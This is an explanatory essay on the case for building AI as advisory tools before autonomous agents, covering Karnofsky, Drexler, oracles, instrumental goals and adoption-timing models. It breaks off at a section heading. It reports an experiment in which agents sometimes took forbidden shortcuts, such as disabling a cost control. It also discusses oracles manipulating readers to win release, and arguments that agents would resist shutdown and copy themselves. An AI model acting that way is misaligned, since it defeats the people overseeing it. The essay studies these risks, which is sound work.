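# Building AI as tools before agents: the case for stages and the criteria for crossing from one to the other

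## Tools, oracles and agents

In writing on AI safety, a tool is an AI system that computes and reports but leaves every action to a person. An agent chooses actions for the outcomes they lead to and carries them out. A route planner that displays the fastest way to the airport is a tool, and a self-driving car that takes its passenger there is an agent. Some researchers propose that developers first build very capable AI as tools, study those tools, and only later let the AI act by itself. Agents have been in wide use since 2025, so the proposal is now mostly about how much more autonomy to grant and to which systems.

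### Karnofsky's distinction

The best-known version of the distinction comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2011 he was evaluating the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which studied how to give a superintelligent machine goals that would be safe for humanity. Karnofsky doubted that such a machine needed goals at all. He argued the point by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who thought the institute's work valuable, and they published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). A year later he included the argument in a long critique of the institute, and that part circulates as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. According to the discussion forum LessWrong, the term "tool AI" comes from that critique.

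In Karnofsky's account a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation. Given a fixed body of data D, the program works out which action A would maximise some quantity P. Only the last instruction differs:

```
best = the action A with the highest predicted P, given data D
tool:   report(best)
agent:  execute(best)
```

The report describes the winning action, the intermediate results it would probably have, and other actions that score well. In the emails, Karnofsky sketched the whole program in a few lines of code. It goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, gives that outcome a score, P, based on what the user asked for, keeps the action with the highest score, and reports it. The code computes P only as a score for a person to read, and no line instructs the computer to make P large.

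Karnofsky's model for this was Google Maps, which compares several routes on such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program gains nothing if the driver accepts, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. He told Tallinn that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless someone hooks the car up to it. The result would be roughly a self-driving car, in which a similar calculation controls the steering and braking, and a passenger who dislikes the route finds out after the car has set off.

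Karnofsky thought nearly all software already worked this way, or could. Even Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could display its candidate answers and their scores without speaking any of them. Wherever programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can leave out the executing. Some people objected that a good calculation may need new data, and that gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool would take its existing data as given and report what further data would help. Once experience had shown that particular steps worked as intended, people could let the tool carry them out without human review. This is a small staged plan. Karnofsky added that a capable tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent.

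Tallinn distrusted one line of the sketch, the function that predicts outcomes. He called it a rug with all the potential problems swept under it, because the sketch didn't show how the function would reach its predictions or what resources it would use up. He also thought the arrangement was unstable, because anyone with such a predictor could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries out each answer. His example was a program that keeps querying the predictor for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that the extension was probably easy to write, but he expected people to hold off until they were very confident that it was safe.

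### Oracles

An oracle is a tool whose only output is answers to questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling such a system and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Researchers are still pursuing the idea. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the "Scientist AI" of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues as a prominent example. Scientist AI combines a model of the world with a question-answering machine.

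Judged by behaviour alone, Karnofsky's tool is an oracle, and in the 2011 emails he was happy to call it one. By 2012 he wanted to keep the two apart. The oracle of the institute's discussions, as he read them, was an agent in a box, a machine with goals of its own that people hope to contain by leaving it only a channel for answers. Such a machine would have a motive to misuse that channel. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) argues that even a perfect box would not solve this problem, because the answers themselves affect the world. The oracle could use them to flatter, bribe or blackmail the reader, or to steer events towards its release. One design in that paper guarantees that the oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer, which removes its motive for slanting the answer. Karnofsky's tool needs no box because it has no such motive to begin with. It might misread a question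 and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason for it to deceive.

Whether a real system fits Karnofsky's description of a tool depends on how it selects what to print. If an engineer asks for a plan for a sturdy bridge, one program might rank plans by how sturdy each bridge would be once built. Another might rank them by what would happen after the engineer read each plan, including how the engineer would react, so an appealing plan could outrank a sound one that the engineer would reject. Commenters worked towards this distinction under *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky by Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 oracle paper. The distinction is probably the most useful idea to keep from the dispute. Both programs print a plan and stop, so the output alone may not reveal which program produced it.

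Armstrong's own objection concerned the summaries a tool would give of its plans. An efficient plan for something large will be a series of opaque steps (fund this laboratory, send that politician an email), so the person choosing between plans depends on the summaries. He argued that a badly designed standard for summaries is as bad as an agent. He was assuming a superintelligent system, and one commenter suspected that Karnofsky had in mind something much weaker and easier to inspect. The objection hardly matters for Google Maps, since anyone can look at the route, but it becomes more serious as users have to take a larger share of a plan on trust.

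### How a language model comes to act

Karnofsky pictured a program whose programmers had written its parts and could tell them apart. Developers make today's language models differently, in stages described by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred experts. In pretraining, developers show a neural network (layers of simple calculating units with adjustable connections) billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the data is text, the network learns to predict what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips and produces a base model that contains a broad range of information.

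Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people have written. Reinforcement learning then rewards some of the model's outputs and makes whatever behaviour produced them more likely. The reward can depend on which answers people prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, on whether an answer passes a check for correctness.

Neither stage produces a network in which a programmer could identify where calculation ends and execution begins. Karnofsky came to see this difficulty. Around 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He saw a greater risk than before that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he didn't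 abandon it.

Still, a language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, engineers add a scaffold: ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out what it proposes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the resulting loop of acting, observing and repeating as the thing that separates an agent from a prompt. (That report reserves "scaffold" for the added modules and calls the software that runs the loop a "harness"; the single word can cover both.)

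In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built Ark, a teaching example that fixes and extends computer programs, and printed its central loop in full, which takes only 18 lines. The software sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with brief reasoning and the name of one action: list the files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. The software performs the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the reply is "finish" or the loop reaches its limit. The model retains nothing between calls, so the record must contain everything it needs to continue the work. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the model in such a loop is still predicting likely text, which the program merely executes.

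Programmers use "tools" to mean the individual actions available to a system, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. That usage is easy to confuse with Karnofsky's, so "affordances" is a clearer word for these actions.

With a commercial model in the loop, Ark solved 8 of 10 small maintenance tasks. Two openly available models that Valente had tried earlier often failed to follow the reply format or write reliable changes. So the competence comes largely from the model, and the loop turns it into action. Tallinn's "master" program was a good forecast of this. The same model can therefore serve as a tool or an agent depending on the software around it, so nobody can tell which it is by looking at the model alone.

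### One request, three arrangements

Take an invented request: get me to Lisbon by Friday evening for under 400 euros.

When the model is used as a tool, it writes an itinerary. The user reads it, notices that it allows forty minutes to change planes in Madrid, asks for another, and then pays on the airline's website. The user can catch mistakes before booking, and has a reason to look for them because a missed connection could mean a night in Madrid.

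A scaffold could also search the airline sites and fill in the forms, but stop before each payment to show a summary and an approval button. This remains close to a tool because the user still decides on every purchase. But the user relies on the summary, and if it omits that the fare is non-refundable, they won't catch the omission when they approve the purchase. This is a smaller version of Armstrong's worry. The user may also tire of the button and switch it off for anything under 50 euros. Karnofsky imagined developers dropping review steps after careful trials, whereas this user would drop one by changing a setting, without such trials.

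In the last arrangement, the user hands over a payment card and goes to bed. The scaffold runs the loop of searching, choosing, paying and booking a room. When the airline cancels the flight overnight, the model outputs a refund claim and an order for a train ticket, though the user never mentioned trains. The user supplied a delegated goal, which is a goal given to the system on purpose, and the system chooses steps according to whether they get the user to Lisbon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a product of this general kind, Manus, an agent that can make purchases online.

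The model might write the same initial itinerary in every case. The cases differ in what the software does with the text and in whether a person sees a plan, a button or a receipt.

### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. For example, an AI agent that books flights needs money and working passwords, and it must still be running if the airline cancels.

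The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the standard case with a chess robot, in a 2008 conference talk published as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He argued that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines and copy itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condensed the argument. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and being switched off means playing none, then it should try to stay on. The same reasoning, which doesn't assume a survival instinct, implies that the robot should also acquire resources, improve its algorithms, copy itself and resist any change to its goal. Omohundro allowed for odd exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to switch itself off. He concluded that autonomous systems need well-designed goals, not that people should never build them.

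Each of those conditionals starts from a goal that the system acts on. Google Maps has no such goal, and staying switched on doesn't raise the score of any route. This difference is the main reason worries about catastrophe centre on agents. A person can refuse a tool's bad advice, but a capable agent with a bad goal would have reason to obstruct anyone who tried to correct it and to take resources that people need. It would also have more ways to do harm. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko point out in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) that a system that acts can exploit security flaws more readily than one that only advises. Tools can be dangerous too. Karnofsky told Tallinn that his imagined super-planner would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would serve a greedy or malicious owner as readily as a decent one.

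The scope of the chess argument is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the modest claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue certain things from the claim that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. It reviews the leading informal and formal arguments for the second claim and concludes that they fail to establish it. It seems fair to ask for an argument that gets from the first claim to the second, since a booking agent, for example, may have a use for a bigger budget without having any reason to steal the money.

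Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested how current agents behave by giving ten models seven realistic office-style computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, a cost control was about to end a long computation, and the agent could either save the work and request an extension or disable the control. Overall, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the shortcuts. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. The researchers caution that taking a shortcut doesn't show why a model did so. Their results are consistent with systems that sometimes finish an assigned task by whatever means remain available, and they offer little evidence of goals that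 nobody assigned.

Three questions follow. Why build tools first, if their advice can do damage and agents are already on sale? Does a tool become an agent only when somebody adds a short loop of code, or can training also make it one by producing a goal that nobody chose? And how could anyone distinguish a tool from a confined agent, when both may give the same answer?

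## The argument for building tools first

The proposal to build AI as tools before agents depends on five premises. Karnofsky's 2012 critique contains most of them in some form, and other writers have since refined or disputed them.

1. The gravest failures, in which people permanently lose control of AI, need a system that pursues goals.
2. Tools can deliver much of the benefit that people want from AI.
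3. Lessons from experiments on tools still hold for agents.
4. Developers can keep to tools for as long as the learning takes.
5. Waiting costs less than the risk it removes.

The case for treating tools as a stage before agents depends on researchers learning things from tools that also apply to agents. Danger and benefit alone would support staying with tools permanently. Suppose researchers studied tools for ten years and nothing they found applied to agents. The first agent would be as risky as it would have been without the delay, and people would have gone ten years without whatever agents could do for them.

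### Whether catastrophe needs an agent

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the modern case against agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that nobody yet knows how to specify an agent's goals so as to rule out unwanted behaviour, and that a small ambiguity in a goal becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at finding ways to satisfy it. They compare this with the law, where people with enough at stake work hard to find loopholes. A system that only explains and predicts has no goal in the world to misspecify. Because the harm could be extreme and its probability is unknown, Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should evaluate a risk carefully before taking it.

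Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had disputed this premise in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, arguing that a powerful planner's advice can be as dangerous as its actions. Karnofsky's sketch, he argued, took for granted how the program would search for plans. A program can't try every possible plan for curing a disease, so it needs some way to decide which ones to consider, and the plan it settles on will depend on that search as well as on the user's request. Yudkowsky thought that a planner able to outdo human experts would, unlike Google Maps, have to do original research and write new programs along the way.

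Like Armstrong, Yudkowsky worried that users would have to take plans on trust. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, the user can't personally verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky thought that requiring plans people understand could also do harm, even though the instruction sounds harmless in English. To follow it, a program would have to model the user, predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and pick the explanation with the best predicted effect. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient despairs and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

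Karnofsky answered that programmers had often built displays that let people understand software too complicated to follow line by line. The program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, blended 107 algorithms. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to find out why the program made a given recommendation, but Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good displays for that. Language models have strengthened Yudkowsky's side, and by about 2016 Karnofsky had come to doubt that modern methods would allow the transparency he had counted on.

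A better reply to Yudkowsky relies on the distinction between the two bridge-planning programs, only one of which took the reader's reaction into account. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave it in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, separated advice chosen for its results from advice chosen for the results it would have if the client followed it. In simplified form, with rejected advice worth nothing:

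```
advice chosen for results:
    highest (chance the client follows it) × (value if followed)

advice chosen for results if followed:
    highest (value if followed)
```

Suppose a shopkeeper asks how to cut the heating bill. Insulation would save 10,000 euros, but the shopkeeper has only a 30% chance of agreeing to the building work. A new thermostat would save 4,000 euros, with a 90% chance of agreement. The first rule values insulation at 3,000 and the thermostat at 3,600, so it recommends the thermostat. It would also favour hiding the mess that insulation involves, since that raises the chance of agreement. The second rule leaves out the chance of agreement, so it recommends insulation, and manipulating the shopkeeper can't improve its score.

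This answers one of Yudkowsky's points, since a planner can be very capable without having any reason to manipulate its user. It does not improve the plans, as Drexler acknowledged. He also expected competition to bring manipulation back. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most popular adviser may be the most seductive one. A language model rewarded for answers that people prefer may similarly learn to please its readers, since preference is close to the chance of agreement in the first rule.

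The argument can still rest on a narrower premise. Tools can do great harm without having goals, but a system seems able to resist correction only if it is an agent, or a tool that training has given a goal nobody specified.

### Drexler's services

Drexler wanted to show how people could have nearly everything they want from advanced AI without building a single, all-purpose agent. He proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task, and called the full collection "comprehensive AI services". Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection's abilities could keep expanding without any single system rewriting itself.

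His simplest example is translation. A translation program improves if it knows more about history, chemistry and psychology, and in principle its knowledge could become superhuman while its task remained turning one text into another. Translation is a good counterexample to the assumption, often made in discussions of superintelligence, that a system with broad knowledge will also have broad aims.

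Engineering design is harder, because a useful design program has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people, which are the features that usually cause alarm. Drexler divided the work among several components. One turns conversation and sketches into a rough description of what the client wants. Another turns that description into technical specifications, consulting the client as needed. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. Other systems screen the results before anyone builds anything. No component has the task of bringing about some state of the world. Drexler regarded human oversight here as part of the product, since the purpose of design is to give clients what they want.

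Not all of Drexler's services are tools. Some drive cars, and he expected the collection to include stable agents built for particular tasks. He wanted to avoid an agent with open-ended goals that keeps transforming itself. His model therefore lies between a world of tools and the world that worried the Singularity Institute. It has held up fairly well. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with seeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services rather than one inscrutable independent agent.

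*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent essay by Drexler, compares the arrangement to a large human project such as a space mission. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems do parts of the work on fixed budgets, and monitors report problems. Drexler argues that bounded tasks don't produce instrumental goals such as self-preservation, because finishing a job on time and within budget isn't an open-ended aim.

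That seems too strong. In the office-task experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, some models took shortcuts that the rules forbade, even though the tasks were small and bounded. An agent with a bounded task has little use for the world's resources, but it can still benefit from using a password it isn't supposed to have. The experiment fits a weaker version of Drexler's claim, that bounding a task limits how far such behaviour goes. Drexler counts reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended job) and deceptive models among the real risks, and treats them as problems of engineering and governance. In 2019 he also thought that the conditions for preventing a collection of services from behaving like an agent needed further study.

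Bengio and colleagues argue that much of the gain in science and medicine wouldn't require agents, because predictions are enough to design good scientific experiments. That is plausible wherever a person would review the result anyway, but less so where speed matters. Drexler's examples were missile defence and financial trading, where a system that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated that an economy restricted to tools would grow 3.8 percentage points a year more slowly on average than one with agents, assuming that the agents are safe.

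### What a tool can teach about an agent

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky predicted that a tool could help so much in building safe agents that earlier theoretical work on the subject would be moot. Researchers could also use the tool to test any goal they were considering for an agent.

Suppose a hospital is considering an agent whose goal is to shorten the waiting list. Researchers could first test the goal by giving it to a tool as a scoring rule and asking which action would score best. If the tool's answer is to stop accepting referrals, they have found a serious flaw in the goal without any patient losing an appointment, whereas an agent would have exposed it by turning people away. They can then revise the rule to count untreated patients and ask again.

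This is the most attractive part of the case for stages, but it relies on Karnofsky's picture of a program with a separate scoring rule that people can replace. A language model has no such part. It is still useful to put the hospital's goal in a prompt and read the resulting plan, but researchers can't assume that an agent trained to shorten waiting lists would act on the goal as the prompt expressed it.

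Yudkowsky's reply includes an argument that supports building tools first, though he made it for another purpose. He argued that a safe planner would require the same expertise as a safe agent, because both need a model of the world and a way of identifying what their users want. He thought the two would be much more alike inside than they look from outside. If so, tools are harder to make safe than Karnofsky supposed, but discoveries about the shared parts should also carry over from one to the other.

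Calibration is a good property to measure in tools first. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Researchers can collect thousands of a tool's predictions, group them by stated probability and count how many came true. An agent built on an overconfident model will probably make overconfident plans. Honesty is harder to measure, but researchers can ask the tool questions whose answers they know, including some where a false answer would please the reader, and see whether its answers change with the audience. They can also record the network's internal activity while it answers and look for patterns that correspond to particular facts or to a statement being false. To measure effects on users, researchers can run an ordinary trial in which one group works with the tool and another without it, then compare the groups' decisions and how often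 people accept bad advice.

None of this shows how a system will behave over months with real powers. Testing a model without access to a bank account can't show whether it would leave the money alone. Researchers can ask the model what it would do, but its answer is only a prediction and may be too favorable. An agent also acts on the results of its earlier actions, so a mistake that would spoil one answer from a tool can spoil everything an agent does afterwards. Other people will respond to the agent, and some will try to exploit it.

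How well measurements of the tool apply to the agent depends on how developers turn one into the other. If they add a scaffold and leave the network unchanged, the measurements at least concern the network that will be acting. If they first train it further by reinforcement learning, they change the network, and some of the old results may no longer hold. A cautious developer would therefore repeat the measurements after every round of training.

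Studying a weak tool to understand a much stronger agent has a similar problem. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that safety research will go moderately well before the decisive systems exist, then improve sharply once researchers can examine the real one, run it in confinement and use it to help with the work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". The model assumes the windfall rather than showing that it would happen, but the assumption is reasonable. It favours running each new model as a tool for a while before letting it act, rather than having one long era of tools followed by an era of agents.

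### Whether the stage would last

Some of Karnofsky's critics thought that people would build agents anyway to gain power ahead of rival teams. He replied that a programmer willing to ignore ordinary caution would also ignore any theory of safe goals, since using it would slow the project down. He thought the sensible response was security that stopped such people from launching unsafe agents. This was a fair answer to the Singularity Institute, whose own plan could be ignored by the same programmers, but it doesn't show that the security would work.

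Karnofsky expected AI to develop as tools because most software merely advises. Yudkowsky made the more mundane objection that most software acts without asking. A computer reallocates its memory without permission, and a car's stability control acts without waiting for the driver's approval. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook the many that act on their own because asking a person is usually not worth the effort.

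Drexler thought the pressure would be weaker for major decisions. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a leader can choose from a short list quickly. He noted that even American nuclear strategy, which allows for a very fast response, is the product of years of planning. He expected senior officials to keep their authority because they would have little to gain by giving it up. That may be right about presidents and generals, but it applies less clearly to a software company deciding whether an engineer has to approve every change.

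Developers did not keep to tools while the learning went on, but the premise can still hold for powers they have not yet given AI. A company might let an agent edit code but not release it, or prepare payments but not send them, until it has evidence from the more limited arrangement. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed rules for granting autonomy in steps. Such limits are easier to defend than a ban on agents because people give up less.

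### The price of waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a mathematical model of how fast a society should adopt a promising but possibly disastrous technology, with generative AI as their motivating case. They don't distinguish tools from agents, but one can read their old, safe technology as tools and the new one as agents.

The model economy has many sectors, and all of them begin with the old technology. The new one makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one comes, it arrives at a random time and damages every sector that has switched, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, on the reasoning that a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. Each year without a disaster makes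 it less likely that there will be one. A planner who wants the highest expected output, less damage, applies this rule to each sector:

```
switch when:
    extra output per year  >  yearly chance that disaster strikes
                              × chance that the sector can't switch back
                              × lasting loss if it can't
```

The expected damage from switching to a new technology falls with each year that passes without a disaster, while the benefit of switching grows as the technology improves. Sectors where the damage would be smallest therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones switch last.

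Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years if it is. They also assumed that half the sectors that had switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back, and that damage ranged from one to five times a sector's output. On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%.

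Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when its potential damage is larger than its output. Its greater power would do more damage in sectors that cannot stop using it. A few years' delay also takes little from the total benefit when future benefits are growing nearly as fast as the planner discounts them. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

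Private firms in the model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. One of their remedies is a staged release that lets low-damage sectors choose freely but bars the others from the new technology until a set date.

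The weak point in using this model to defend a tool stage is its assumption that society learns with time, however little anyone uses the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption might either speed up learning or increase the risk. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so society learns nothing if no one adopts it.

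Learning by adopting can reverse the advice. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and a harm of 5 if it is harmful, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If people can't learn anything, adoption is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 20%. If they can learn by adopting, and can withdraw when they find harm, it is worthwhile up to about 32%. The first period is then partly an experiment, and being able to stop limits the harm it can do. When adoption is irreversible, Gans also finds a case for caution, and sometimes for adopting a little and watching the results.

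Which model applies depends on the fault. Overconfidence will show up in a laboratory, so there is little reason to release an agent to find it. A tendency to misuse real authority may show up only when the agent has some, and Gans has the better argument about that fault if people can take the authority back. They can take it back from a booking agent, but might not be able to do so from a highly capable agent that resists being switched off, which is the case the proposal for stages mainly concerns.

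Bostrom also objects to long delays, because about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligent system might cure. In his simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching at once therefore increases their life expectancy unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. The 97% figure depends on counting only people who already exist, valuing the thousandth year of life as highly as the next one, and comparing launching now with never launching.

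When Bostrom allows for delay, varying rates of safety progress and some aversion to gambling with one's life, in many versions of his model the best course is to move quickly until the system is ready and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He adds that tools might justify a much longer wait for a safe agent if earlier AI produced effective treatments for ageing, because fewer people would die in the meantime. He doubts that such treatments would arrive quickly, since clinical trials take years.

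Bostrom's model also includes safety tests, so a launch depends on their results rather than on a date. The tests he imagines are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe would pass four times out of five.

### A worked example

The benefit of a tool stage depends heavily on how well developers check the systems, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a safe agent is worth 10, an unsafe one is worth −100, and 10% of the agents developers would build are unsafe. A tool stage subtracts 2 for the research and delay. At the end of the stage, developers reject the systems that look dangerous, including 10% of the safe ones.

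```
release at once:         0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100                  = −1
stage catching 80%:      0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 − 2  =  4.1
stage catching 20%:      0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 − 2  = −1.9
never building agents:                                            0
```

If 10% of agents are unsafe, releasing them is a bad bet. A stage that catches 80% of the unsafe ones makes it a good bet, because only about 2.4% of the agents that pass are unsafe. If the stage catches only 20%, 9% of those that pass are unsafe. That is hardly better than the original 10%, and developers have also paid for the stage and discarded some good systems. They would have done better to release the agents without the stage, and better still to build no agents.

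The plan is worth 10c − 3.9, where c is the catch rate as a fraction. It is better than immediate release if c is above 29%, but better than never building agents only if c is above 39%. If c is between 29% and 39%, a developer could truthfully say that the stage had made things safer, even though the world would be better off without the agents.

The catch rate depends on how well lessons from the tool transfer to the agent. Suppose the checks find nine out of ten dangerous faults already present in the tool, and none that appear only when the system has real powers. The catch rate then reaches 39% only if at least 43% of the dangerous faults are present in the tool. If most of the danger comes from later training or from long experience in the world, even excellent research on tools won't be enough.

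The example leaves out two benefits of the plan: developers could repair a rejected system instead of discarding it, and the tools would be useful in themselves. It also leaves out competitors, who might release an unsafe agent while the careful developer was still testing. The result also depends on the initial risk. If only 2% of agents were unsafe, immediate release would be worth 7.8, while a stage that caught every unsafe agent would be worth 6.8. Someone who thinks agents are that safe could agree that tools would teach us everything Karnofsky hoped and still favor immediate release.

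## Why people turn tools into agents

Someone who owns a good tool usually has a reason to let it act. The extra software can be short (Valente's loop is 18 lines), and removing an approval step saves somebody time. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, written long before language-model agents were on sale, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argued that these incentives make a world of tools unstable. Gwern expected agents to beat tools in the market because they do the work instead of advising on it. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to compute, read and try will learn more than one that takes whatever data it gets.

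### The reviewer as a bottleneck

Suppose a job takes ten minutes of machine time and then ten minutes of a person's review, and the machine becomes 100 times faster.

```
                        machine   review   total
at the start:            10     +   10   =  20    minutes
machine 100× faster:      0.1   +   10   =  10.1  minutes
the same, no review:      0.1   +    0   =   0.1  minutes
```

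The faster machine only halves the total time, because the review takes as long as before. Dropping the review then cuts the job to six seconds, making it 101 times as fast. With the slow machine, dropping it would only have doubled the speed. The reviewer is no worse at the job than before, but keeping one now slows the work by a much larger factor.

Gwern takes this from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer engineering about how much speeding up one step can speed up a whole process. The essay's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast.

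The arithmetic is less severe outside trading. It describes a single job, but a firm with thousands of independent jobs can pay for more reviewers and finish just as many each day. It can also review only a sample. Checking one job in ten brings the average down to 1.1 minutes per job, which keeps most of the gain and would still reveal a common fault. Sampling won't stop a bad job that nobody checked, so it suits product descriptions better than payments that the firm can't recall.

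Gwern also doubts that the human reviewer stays useful. In "advanced chess", people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let several programs do most of the play and picked among their suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misplaced click. People who rarely make decisions themselves also lose the skill to check them, as drivers do when they always follow satellite navigation.

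People may become redundant more slowly in other fields than in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A doctor who reviews an AI's plan for shortening a hospital's waiting list knows which patients the staff would be ashamed to turn away. That knowledge stays useful as the AI gets better at planning, but only if the doctor has time to read the plan.

Programmers have already loosened their control over AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code, reports that Anthropic's own staff went from stepping in 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users also let the agent act without asking more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of sessions among newcomers to over 40% among people with 750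 or more sessions.

These users had some grounds for trusting the agent more, since the results were improving. Anthropic thought they could have trusted it even more. The longest stretches of unbroken work, about one in a thousand, lasted around 42 minutes. METR, a testing organisation, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison overstates the gap, because an agent may need far less time than a person for the same task. Still, it suggests that habit and caution, which can fade quickly, limited autonomy more than ability did.

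### Acting in order to learn

Gwern's other argument would apply even if nobody minded waiting for a reviewer. Suppose an engineer knows only that a part fails somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and wants to find the temperature to within one degree. Choosing all the tests in advance would require about a thousand, one for each degree. If each test can depend on the last, ten are enough, because the engineer can start at 512, move to 256 or 768, and keep halving the range.

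Machine-learning researchers call this active learning, and Gwern cites theoretical results showing similar savings. Similar choices arise throughout AI. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, a program can select the examples the network will learn most from, or adjust how strongly the network changes after a mistake. Another program can design the network itself. A system can even run experiments in the world and learn from the results.

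Gwern's most vivid example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. Then it played against itself, reached positions that no human game contained, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a program that has studied only their games may respond badly to a terrible move because it has never seen anyone punish one.

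The evidence that choice improves learning is convincing, but it is a weaker argument against tools than it seems because Gwern uses "action" so broadly. A network that gives more weight to some words in a sentence isn't acting on the world, and all of today's language models do this, including those that only answer questions. AlphaGo experimented inside a game. Karnofsky's tool could use all of these methods and still leave every outside action to a person. Real-world experiments do require outside action. The tool could recommend a test for someone else to carry out, as Karnofsky proposed, but a laboratory would then wait for that person after every result, so the argument about learning becomes the earlier argument about speed.

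YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what each viewer would watch next. Its engineers replaced this with a form of reinforcement learning that accounts for the later effects of recommendations. According to Gwern, the lead researcher said in a 2019 talk that the change was the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and that the new method could "lead the users toward a different state".

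The page still showed a list of videos and the viewer still clicked on one, so the system had gained no new affordances. But it now chose the list for its effect on the viewer. This is the first rule in the shopkeeper's heating bill example, under which the adviser considers how the client will react. For ordinary commercial reasons, the company had made its tool more like an agent by changing what it rewarded the system for.

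### Whether an agent can always match a tool

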